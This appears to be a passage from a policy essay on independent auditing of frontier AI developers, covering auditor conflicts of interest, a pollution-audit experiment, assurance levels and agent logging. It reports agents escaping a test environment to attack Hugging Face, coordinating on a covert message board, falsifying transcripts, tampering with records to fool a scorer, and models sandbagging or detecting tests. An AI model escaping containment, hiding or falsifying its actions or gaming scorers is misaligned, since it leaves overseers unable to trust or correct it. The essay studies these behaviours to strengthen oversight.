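Developers also have reasons to want accurate answers. A serious failure would drive away customers and perhaps lead to lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues credit competitive, reputational and legal pressures with getting most leading developers to do some safety testing. But the company benefits from a release immediately, while the harm from a missed flaw may come much later and fall on other people.

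Companies do publish results that embarrass them, such as OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research. Anthropic's finding that its testers seldom refused dangerous commands was less damaging to the company than it seems, because it supported the switch to auto mode. Readers need to consider which decision a company was trying to justify when it published a result.

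### Auditors who need the auditee

An outside auditor doesn't sell AI models, but it usually needs the developer's money or cooperation. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations are funded by both philanthropy and payments from developers. Contracts can forbid fees that depend on the result, but they can't remove the auditor's incentive to please the developer as long as the developer decides who gets the next contract.

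An evaluator that refuses developers' money and is funded by donations still needs access to the next model, which developers grant voluntarily. If a harsh report brings bad press, the developer may invite a different evaluator next time, and evaluators can understand this without being threatened. Contracts are usually confidential, and sometimes the public isn't told who the evaluator was, so outsiders can't tell how free it was to disagree.

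Other industries limit an auditor's dependence on one client, often by treating 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees as the danger level. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that. An auditor that split all its work equally among the six companies that promised in December to hire an external auditor would earn about 17% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

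A company can also get a lenient audit without influencing the auditor. Honest experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so if a company talks to five of them and hires the most lenient, the auditor's conclusion will be sincere but biased by the selection. Over time, lenient auditors will also get more business and train more new auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to discourage companies from shopping around for lenient audits. These terms would stop a company from bargaining over access or publication rights, but it could still choose the auditor whose judgement is most lenient.

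Auditors also have a conflict of interest when they assess companies they have advised. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House's September agreement with AI companies calls for independent assessments without defining independence, so a firm might judge controls it had helped design. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

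Credit ratings provide good evidence on what happens when assessors also sell consulting to the companies they assess. A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and some agencies also sell the company advice. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used a rule that made Indian agencies disclose these payments, and compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that also sold the company advice rated it on average 0.3 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than agencies that didn't. The gap was larger when the company paid more for the advice.

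The consulting clients defaulted more often than other companies with the same rating, and again the effect grew with the payments. This suggests that the agencies did not give these clients higher ratings because they knew them better. A third of a notch is small, but all the companies paid for their ratings, so Baghai and Becker measured only the additional effect of paying for consulting. The agencies kept their consulting work in separate subsidiaries, but this evidently did not remove the bias.

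Shares and job offers tie individuals to developers. Many experts on the most capable models own shares in the companies that make them, and shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company being audited, but would let other team members own some if they disclose it. They allow this because so few people are qualified. They estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on assessing the safety of leading models, roughly 15 to 20 of them at Apollo Research.

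People in this small field often move between developers, auditors and governments. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. By the time it appeared in November, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, one of its advisers had joined OpenAI, and another writer worked for the California office that receives companies' incident reports. The guide discloses these moves, and nothing suggests that they changed its contents. But readers cannot know which current auditors hope to work for the companies they audit.

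Friendship may compromise auditors as much as money does. Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that when auditors get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, the people they must criticise become "almost your friends". The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, which makes it difficult for them to keep their distance.

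### Governments and public testers

Governments can have conflicts of interest too. A government may want AI for its army, hope that its own companies will beat foreign ones, and fear blame for slowing the economy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that public agencies require audits of the AI they buy, with especially strong rules for health and defence. This would create valuable demand for audits, but a defence ministry that badly wants a system would also decide whether the audit of that system was good enough.

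Public testing bodies share some of the private evaluators' problems. Where no law requires developers to give access to their models, a government institute also depends on their goodwill. Governments rarely publish their assessments. Britain's AISI publishes more than most, but Brundage and colleagues still describe its reporting as limited.

AISI's hacking tests in July, in which its agents acted against real people, illustrate another conflict of interest, because AISI investigated the incident itself. A tester in that position has more interest in examining the model's strange behaviour than in asking why the model could reach the internet. AISI disclosed the incident and unflattering details of its own set-up, so there is no sign of a cover-up. But an outside investigator would have been more convincing, just as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in was more convincing because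 METR and another research group looked into it.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test so far of whether better incentives make auditors more honest is a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtiest plants to submit an annual pollution audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollution in three seasons. There were rules to keep auditors honest. The regulator had to recertify them every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licence for a false report.

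Neither the regulator nor industry trusted the system. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking them. The regulator barely read the reports because it thought they were useless, and industry went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up.

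The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
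3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also secretly repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for airborne dust and soot, and placed 73% just below it, but the engineers found that 59% were over the limit. In about 29% of readings across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported that a plant complied when it did not.

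Under the new system this figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned than at plants that hired it, so the drop did not come simply from better auditors replacing worse ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the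 difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Accurate audits reduced pollution from the plants that polluted most, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants cut pollution because a bad report had consequences for them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of its actions against those that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of its actions against those just over the limit.

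Duflo and colleagues introduced the audit reforms together, so they cannot say which mattered most. They think the reforms depended on each other. Without re-checks, a plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor, and without random assignment, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They estimate, very roughly, that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Two years may have been too short for the auditors and the engineers to start colluding.

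In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also require a second check of the auditors' work.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Auditors in Gujarat's old system had the same basic conflict of interest as AI auditors, because they worked for the companies they judged. The system already had many of the safeguards now proposed for AI. Gujarat certified its auditors, rotated them and threatened to revoke their licences, but 29% of readings still falsely showed compliance. AI companies should not expect certifying auditors to achieve more.

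The re-checks used in pollution audits are harder to apply to AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure polluted water again a week later and expect a similar result. An AI company may have changed its model by then, and two good evaluators can get different results even from the same model. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could pollute less on those days, but the engineers solved this by arriving unannounced. Unannounced checks are much less useful if an AI model can recognise that it is being tested.

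The law also set a numerical standard that Gujarat's auditors could compare their readings with. AI developers mostly write their own thresholds, and many important judgements, such as whether a safeguard is good enough, cannot be expressed as a number. An inspector could catch an AI auditor who invented test results far more easily than one who interpreted real results too generously.

The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, and hundreds of plants. Only a handful of organisations are able to audit a leading AI developer, so assigning them by lottery would offer much less protection. Each would also need months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues foresaw this problem for financial auditing and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year.

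The Gujarat design therefore suits the narrow, repeatable parts of an AI audit best. An inspector could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests of a filter on a saved copy of the same model, or recount the approvals in a log. For broader judgements, the experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that auditors respond to incentives and that appealing to their professionalism is not enough.

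### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it takes away | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a pool, funded by a levy on developers | The auditee's power to withhold the fee | The auditee may still choose the auditor and control access |
| Payment by insurers or large customers | The auditee's power to withhold the fee | The new payers may want a particular answer |
| Appointment by lottery | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Few auditors to draw from |
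| Appointment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient auditor | The government's own interests |
| Cooling-off periods between jobs | The prospect of moving straight to the auditee | Friendships, and a smaller pool of experts |
| Disclosure of ties | Secrecy | The ties themselves |
| A body that inspects auditors | The auditor's confidence that nobody will check | The need for agreed standards, and pressure on the inspectors |

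Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to having the auditee pay the auditor, but do not recommend one because there is so little evidence. They call for progress by the end of 2026. The six companies' December promise keeps the usual arrangement, in which companies hire their own auditors.

Payment by insurers has received particular attention because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. That is a good argument when the insurer covers the risk in question, but it can fail, as the bond market shows. American insurers own many corporate bonds, and their regulators let them hold less capital against bonds with higher ratings. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) explains that an insurer may therefore want a generous rating even when it pays for the rating itself. An insurer could likewise want lenient AI audits if a good result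 reduced the capital it had to hold.

Credit ratings have not clearly improved where investors pay for them. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies that issuers pay. Of these three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and had similar or lower accuracy. Because the comparison included only one investor-paid agency, that agency's own strengths and weaknesses could easily hide the effect of who pays. Still, changing who pays does not look like a sufficient remedy.

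Having someone other than the developer appoint the auditor seems more promising, because the developer can't shop for a lenient auditor and the auditor needn't fear losing the next contract. If the government wants the technology, choosing the auditor by lottery is better than letting a regulator choose. But a developer will reasonably object to showing its secrets to a randomly chosen auditor, so the lottery would need to draw from a list of auditors who had already passed security checks, and the developer must not control that list.

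In a field this small, a long cooling-off period can exclude too many people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that in such cases, recent employees of AI companies could do specific technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the lead auditor understands the work well enough to overrule them.

Disclosure is the least expensive remedy, but also the weakest. Baghai and Becker found inflated ratings in years when Indian credit rating agencies already had to disclose their consulting fees. The rule may have reduced the problem, and nobody could have measured it without the rule. Disclosure is therefore worth having, though it mostly helps people who can act on it.

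Brundage and colleagues want an inspecting body modelled on the PCAOB, which the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal. It would set standards, examine finished audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Accreditation matters only if auditors sometimes lose it, and in Gujarat licensing achieved little when nobody repeated the auditors' measurements. If a government could adopt only two remedies at first, the best pair would probably be to have someone other than the auditee appoint the auditor and to have an inspector repeat part of the work. Payment from a pooled fund would soon have to follow, since assigned auditors still have to be paid.

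### The case for letting companies assess themselves

The case for self-assessment is stronger than its critics usually admit. A developer's staff know how the system works, where the old code is and which warnings people ignore. METR said that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Insiders can also study dangerous information without sending it to another organisation, and they can act within minutes, whereas an outsider may first have to negotiate a contract. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as relying on this expertise, because it lets companies design their own safety practices and asks them to disclose the evidence.

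Outside audits can also make discussions within a company less candid. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of an evaluator, or move awkward discussions to a channel the evaluator can't see. An unpublished internal review in which employees speak openly might prevent more harm than a public audit for which they have rehearsed their answers.

These are strong reasons for companies to test their own systems and for outsiders to start from what the staff know, but weaker reasons to accept the company's conclusion. The operators of the plants in Gujarat also knew more about their own chimneys than any auditor, and that knowledge did not reach the regulator. Familiarity with a system can also make its faults harder to see. One METR employee found several weaknesses at Anthropic that nobody had known about, even though the company's own experts had built the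 monitoring and worked with it every day.

The argument about speed applies more to actions than to claims. A company should stop a dangerous agent immediately, without asking permission, but it can wait for an outside check before telling customers that the agent is now safe. If even that check would take too long, the company can at least limit its freedom to choose a flattering answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* proposes that developers publish in advance which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk. In the cyber filter example, the team would have had to specify its attacks, the number of runs and the acceptable failure rate before the first test, then report the failed run and the reason for repeating it.

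## What an auditor needs to see, and how much confidence each level of access buys

An auditor with no conflict of interest can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company shows it too little. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to AI models as ordinary users. This access is enough to test some claims but useless for testing others.

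Suppose a company says that its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, that a monitor watches every AI agent its staff use, and that a safety committee reviews each model before release. An auditor could test the chatbot from outside the company, but would need internal access to check the monitor and the committee.

### What each kind of access can settle

Public documents let an auditor check what a company promised and whether its publications contradict each other. This can be enough to find a possible breach, as the Midas Project did when it noticed that OpenAI's risk ratings were missing. But an auditor can't confirm from public documents that a company's safety committee ever met, because the company decides what to publish.

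An auditor with ordinary access can send requests to the released model and read its answers. A single successful attack refutes the claim that the chatbot always refuses harmful requests. When an attack fails, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The company can also see the auditor's tests and train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's tests without permission.

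An auditor who can switch the filters off learns how much of the protection comes from the model. Some companies also have "helpful-only" versions, which rarely refuse, and testing one gives an idea of the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. Access to the model's internals goes further. It includes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the values the model computes while it answers. An auditor can use these to retrain the model and bring out hidden abilities, or to look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. But Rost warns that even full disclosure of a model's internals may not reveal whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

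An auditor can use internal documents, such as release checklists, incident reports, records of decisions and logs of how the company used its computers, to work out whether the committee met before the release, who approved it and which warnings they had seen. The company also wrote these documents, but mostly for its own use, and someone who wanted to fake a review afterwards would have to make many of them consistent. A signed statement from management that the review took place is much weaker evidence, because it is only a formal self-attestation.

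Interviews help an auditor find out how people make decisions in practice. An engineer may mention that the monitor doesn't cover an old tool, and that nobody has written this down. But employees can be mistaken, or hold back out of loyalty or fear, so interviews are more useful for finding the right records than for replacing them.

All of this evidence describes the past. Live monitoring automatically alerts an auditor when the company changes a filter or starts using a new model. Only this kind of access can show that a control stays on after the auditor leaves.

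### Why testing a model cannot verify claims about a company

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much a test of a released model can miss. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Customers had no access to it, so testing OpenAI's products would not have uncovered its behaviour.

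Companies also run the same model in different ways. They may give it more tools in one product or relax a filter for certain customers, so a good result in one set-up may not hold in another. Combining safe parts can also produce something unsafe. For example, a model that refuses to write a whole computer virus may still write harmless-looking pieces of it in separate conversations. Conversely, a model with a tendency to deceive may do little damage inside a system that tightly limits its actions.

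Claims about security mostly concern buildings, passwords and people. A company could protect its public service well but keep the model's weights on a badly guarded server. A thief who copied the weights could then run the model without the company's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

To check a claim about a release decision, an auditor needs to establish the order of events. A model that passes every safety test today may have been released before anyone ran those tests. The auditor therefore needs dated records and access to the people who were there.

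An auditor can be right about the part of a company it examined but wrong about the company as a whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". To avoid this, they want the lead auditor to examine the company's models and their software, its computing hardware, and its decision-making together. The hardware matters because unexplained use of computer chips may be the only sign of a model that the company did not mention.

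### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit. The levels measure the auditor's confidence in its findings, not the company's safety, so an audit at a high level can still find that the company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
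|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
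| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, safety communications and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or a flaw in well-studied cryptography | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried hard to evade them |

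The cost estimates are very uncertain guesses. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as an early goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. Some other industries would not call such a limited review an audit.

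The largest practical step is probably from AAL-1 to AAL-2, where auditors gather most of the evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on the company's statements. They rerun some of the company's tests, compare its written procedures with what staff do, and check that the model they examine is the one customers get. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a model hidden in a department the auditor did not sample.

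These limits matter most when an audit clears a company, so readers should ask about the audit's level mainly in that case. An AAL-1 auditor who gets past a filter has disproved the claim that nobody can, and a more expensive audit would add nothing to that. But if the auditor finds no way past the filter, the strength of that finding depends heavily on how long the auditor tried and what the company allowed it to see.

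Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

The hardest problem for an auditor at these levels is knowing that the company has left out nothing important, when the omission may be as small as one disabled safety feature or a copy of the weights on a USB stick. One proposed solution is compute accounting, which compares the work a company says it did with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the auditor can account for 97% of that, the remaining 3% is still equivalent to 3,000 chips running all month, far more than anyone needs to retrain a model to ignore its safeguards. Compute accounting can therefore rule out a large secret project much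 more easily than a small dangerous one. Brundage and colleagues would add rewards for whistleblowers, who might know about small projects that the accounting misses.

Secrecy is another obstacle, because the information that would convince an outsider is often what a company most wants to protect. A cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" might help. It lets a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else about the model, but it needs too much computing power to be practical for large models. The top levels also require monitoring that continues for years and detects every important change, and nobody has yet built such a system for a leading developer.

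The levels rank audits mainly by how well they would withstand a dishonest company. Brundage and colleagues expected to have "at least a few months" before AI systems could undermine an audit with sophisticated schemes. Six months later, agents at OpenAI were tampering with the records of their own actions to try to fool an automatic scorer. Although they weren't targeting an auditor, auditors can no longer assume that an honest company's records are accurate.

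### When a conclusion expires

An auditor might report that a filter stopped all 300 test attacks on 3 November. That finding will remain true, but the company can update the model, loosen the filter or give the agent a new tool at any time, and after any of these changes the filter might no longer stop the same attacks.

Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If the company changes one of these in an important way, the conclusion should be flagged or downgraded until somebody has checked it again. An aviation company must likewise apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

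How often an auditor should check something depends on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's culture and management once or twice a year, and doing an extra review after a major event such as a release or a serious incident. Settings and model behaviour can change within hours, so they need automatic monitoring.

The system being audited may change during a slow audit. Suppose a company makes an important change every two months on average, at random times. The chance that it makes none during a three-month audit is about 22% (e⁻¹·⁵ ≈ 0.22), so the system will usually have changed by the end. An AAL-2 audit of a fast-moving company therefore needs some monitoring even to be accurate on the day it is published.

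There is also no agreement on which changes should void an audit. If every change does, no audit will last a week, but if the company decides, it will be tempted to call its changes minor. The auditor could settle this in advance by listing the changes that would void the audit, such as any new model version or any reduction in what the monitor covers.

### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

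The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of how access helps an investigator. Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not know about this until a week later, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

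OpenAI then invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no fee, in line with METR's policy, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. That alone is about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

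The two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was reasonable because the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were especially likely to cheat. But the answer also shifts some blame away from OpenAI.

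Much of what the public might want to know was out of scope:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate
- similar behaviour during training since May, and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

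#### How the evidence grew

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. It had also found an improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate with each other, although they were supposed to be isolated. The investigators asked for more data, and by the end of the first visit they had about 285 transcripts and a full copy of the board. They told OpenAI that they still could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

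On the second visit they measured this by picking 100 random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The earlier sets had come from searches for signs of an intrusion, but this one included every agent that a simple search could link to the board.

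The investigators repeated the test once they had about 1,300 transcripts. This time they could link 99 of the 100 messages to an agent in their data. If the sample was random, they could be 95% confident that the agents they were missing wrote at most about 5% of the messages. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The wider data changed their understanding of the incident. They learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was part of the name of an agent directing much of the work, not a stage of the agents' project as they had thought. They discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and would have missed this if they had published after the two days originally planned. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, but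 they could not rule out having missed better ones.

#### What the investigators could settle

About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These findings are strong because the investigators had nearly all the relevant transcripts, could compare them with the messages, and had measured what was missing.

They also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because the agents wrongly believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. News reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to generate those themselves. The conclusion about motive is somewhat less certain, because it depends on the agents' written reasoning and on an AI model's classification of that reasoning. An outsider with only Hugging Face's records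 could hardly have reached it.

The access was too limited to establish why the model behaved this way. An investigator needs to rerun the model with a different instruction to find out whether that instruction would have prevented the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI had shut down the main model and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

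The METR and Redwood investigation is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents much more closely, but the investigators did not check this, and they did not see OpenAI's own report before both reports appeared on 26 August. A reader who knows only that METR and Redwood "investigated the incident" could easily assume that they had checked the fix.

I think AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale would be a generous rating for what the work reveals about OpenAI as a company. But the evidence about what the agents did in one week of July was far better than an AAL-1 audit normally provides.

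#### How independent it was

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. It also commented on several drafts. The published report marks the important redactions, which include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

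METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried while writing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating the redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. Very few auditors would put this in writing, and the admission makes the rest of their report more credible. It also confirms that dependence on access can influence even investigators who take no fee.

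The investigation was not fully independent verification, because OpenAI controlled much of the evidence and had a say over what the public could read. To its credit, OpenAI extended the work twice, and its own calculation confirmed that the earlier data was badly incomplete. But it chose to do these things, and a company with more to hide could have offered the same terms and not invited the investigators back.

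### The case against deep access

Companies have good reasons to keep auditors out. A model's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and whoever steals them can use the model without its safeguards. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker defeat them. An auditor may also work for a competitor, and export controls can make it illegal to show some information to foreign nationals.

Auditors are also attractive targets for thieves. METR (2026) described two near misses. In March, an attacker stole a key for using publicly available models from a server that a researcher had set up outside METR's systems. The attacker used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, and METR was slow to notice because its ordinary work also involves enormous usage. In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to the most advanced models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. Around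 the same time, a bug in one of those systems made some confidential model outputs accessible in principle. An outside security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either case.

These incidents are a better argument for putting strict conditions on access than for refusing it. Brundage and colleagues suggest several such conditions, most of them borrowed from other fields.

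The simplest way to protect a company's sensitive data during an audit is for auditors to work at the company, or on devices that it supplies and monitors, so that the data never leaves its control. The investigators at OpenAI worked on its premises. This protects the company well, but the company can decide how long the auditor stays and may be able to watch what the auditor is testing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that prevent leaks and also stop the company from observing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried such a system, but only with small models.

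Another condition is to restrict who sees what. When companies negotiate a merger, they sometimes appoint a "clean team" that can read the other side's secrets but takes no part in decisions where those secrets would be an unfair advantage. METR similarly divides its data into four categories and limits access to the two most sensitive. These limits worked in March, when an attacker broke into the server of a researcher who had no access to sensitive data. The bug in May was more worrying because somebody had put confidential outputs into the wrong database, where the limits did not protect them.

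Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of the report for different readers. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. An arbitrator or standards body would settle disputes over what to leave out. This would clearly improve on the terms at OpenAI, because a right to remove anything that is not public covers embarrassing facts as well as trade secrets, and readers have to rely on the auditor's willingness to object. A better contract would list the permitted reasons for a redaction and require the auditor to mark each one.

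Some information may be too dangerous for any outsider to see, in which case the auditor can leave any claim that depends on it unverified and explain why. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors may do when a client withholds its records.

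## Records that the governed system does not write

An auditor with full access to a company's files can still reach the wrong conclusion if the AI system wrote those files. OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some transcripts that investigators of the Hugging Face break-in relied on. Even an honest agent's log can be hard to verify, because it usually comes from the agent's harness, the program that runs the agent, carries out its tool calls and records what happened, and often nothing else records the same actions. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) states that "the record is produced by the suspects" and proposes a design for investigating accidents that involve several agents.

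Financial auditors have long compared a company's cash book with its bank statement, which the company didn't write. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the bank is a party outside the governed system that keeps its own record of the agent's actions.

### One claim and five states of evidence

Zhao uses an imaginary firm to show what a second writer adds. The firm's agent summarises documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". To make this claim auditable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, and ties it to version 3 of a written policy. The policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission, called a grant, before the email goes out. The grant must include the recipient and the attachment's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. One grant can cover several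 documents for the same recipient, so staff can approve a batch at once.

The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server run by the firm's identity team records the grants, and a mail gateway run by the IT department records every external delivery. The verdict depends on which of these records the auditor has.

- Settings only. The auditor can see that the agent may email any address and that its software includes an approval step. Settings don't record any emails, so the claim about March is undecidable. The auditor needs delivery records to get any further.
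- Three matching records. The agent's log lists an email on 4 March and names a grant. The server recorded a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later, with the same recipient and hash. This email met the policy, but the claim about the whole month needs the same match for every other delivery.
- A click without a grant. On 6 March the agent sent a document to a press address after a user confirmed it in the agent's chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant for it. This one email contradicts the claim for all of March.
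- A lost log. The agent's log names no grant for another email, and the server's log for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage. The grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable, and it would be wrong to report a violation. A surviving copy of the server's log would settle it. The auditor should still report the loss as a failure of record-keeping.
- A signed log and an extra email. The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the account. It stays undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender.

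The press email is the most instructive case because it looks approved in the agent's own log. That log records only that somebody using a certain account clicked a button in software the agent's team controls. A draft standard from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, says that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The user may well have wanted to send the document, but the auditor can establish only that the firm didn't follow its policy.

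### Why the agent's log cannot support the claim

Zhao proves that no amount of care in reading the agent's log would be enough. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with valid grants, and its log lists both.
2. Now suppose it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The log still lists the same two emails.
3. The firm's claim is true in the first history and false in the second. An auditor who reads only the log sees the same thing in both cases and must give the same verdict.
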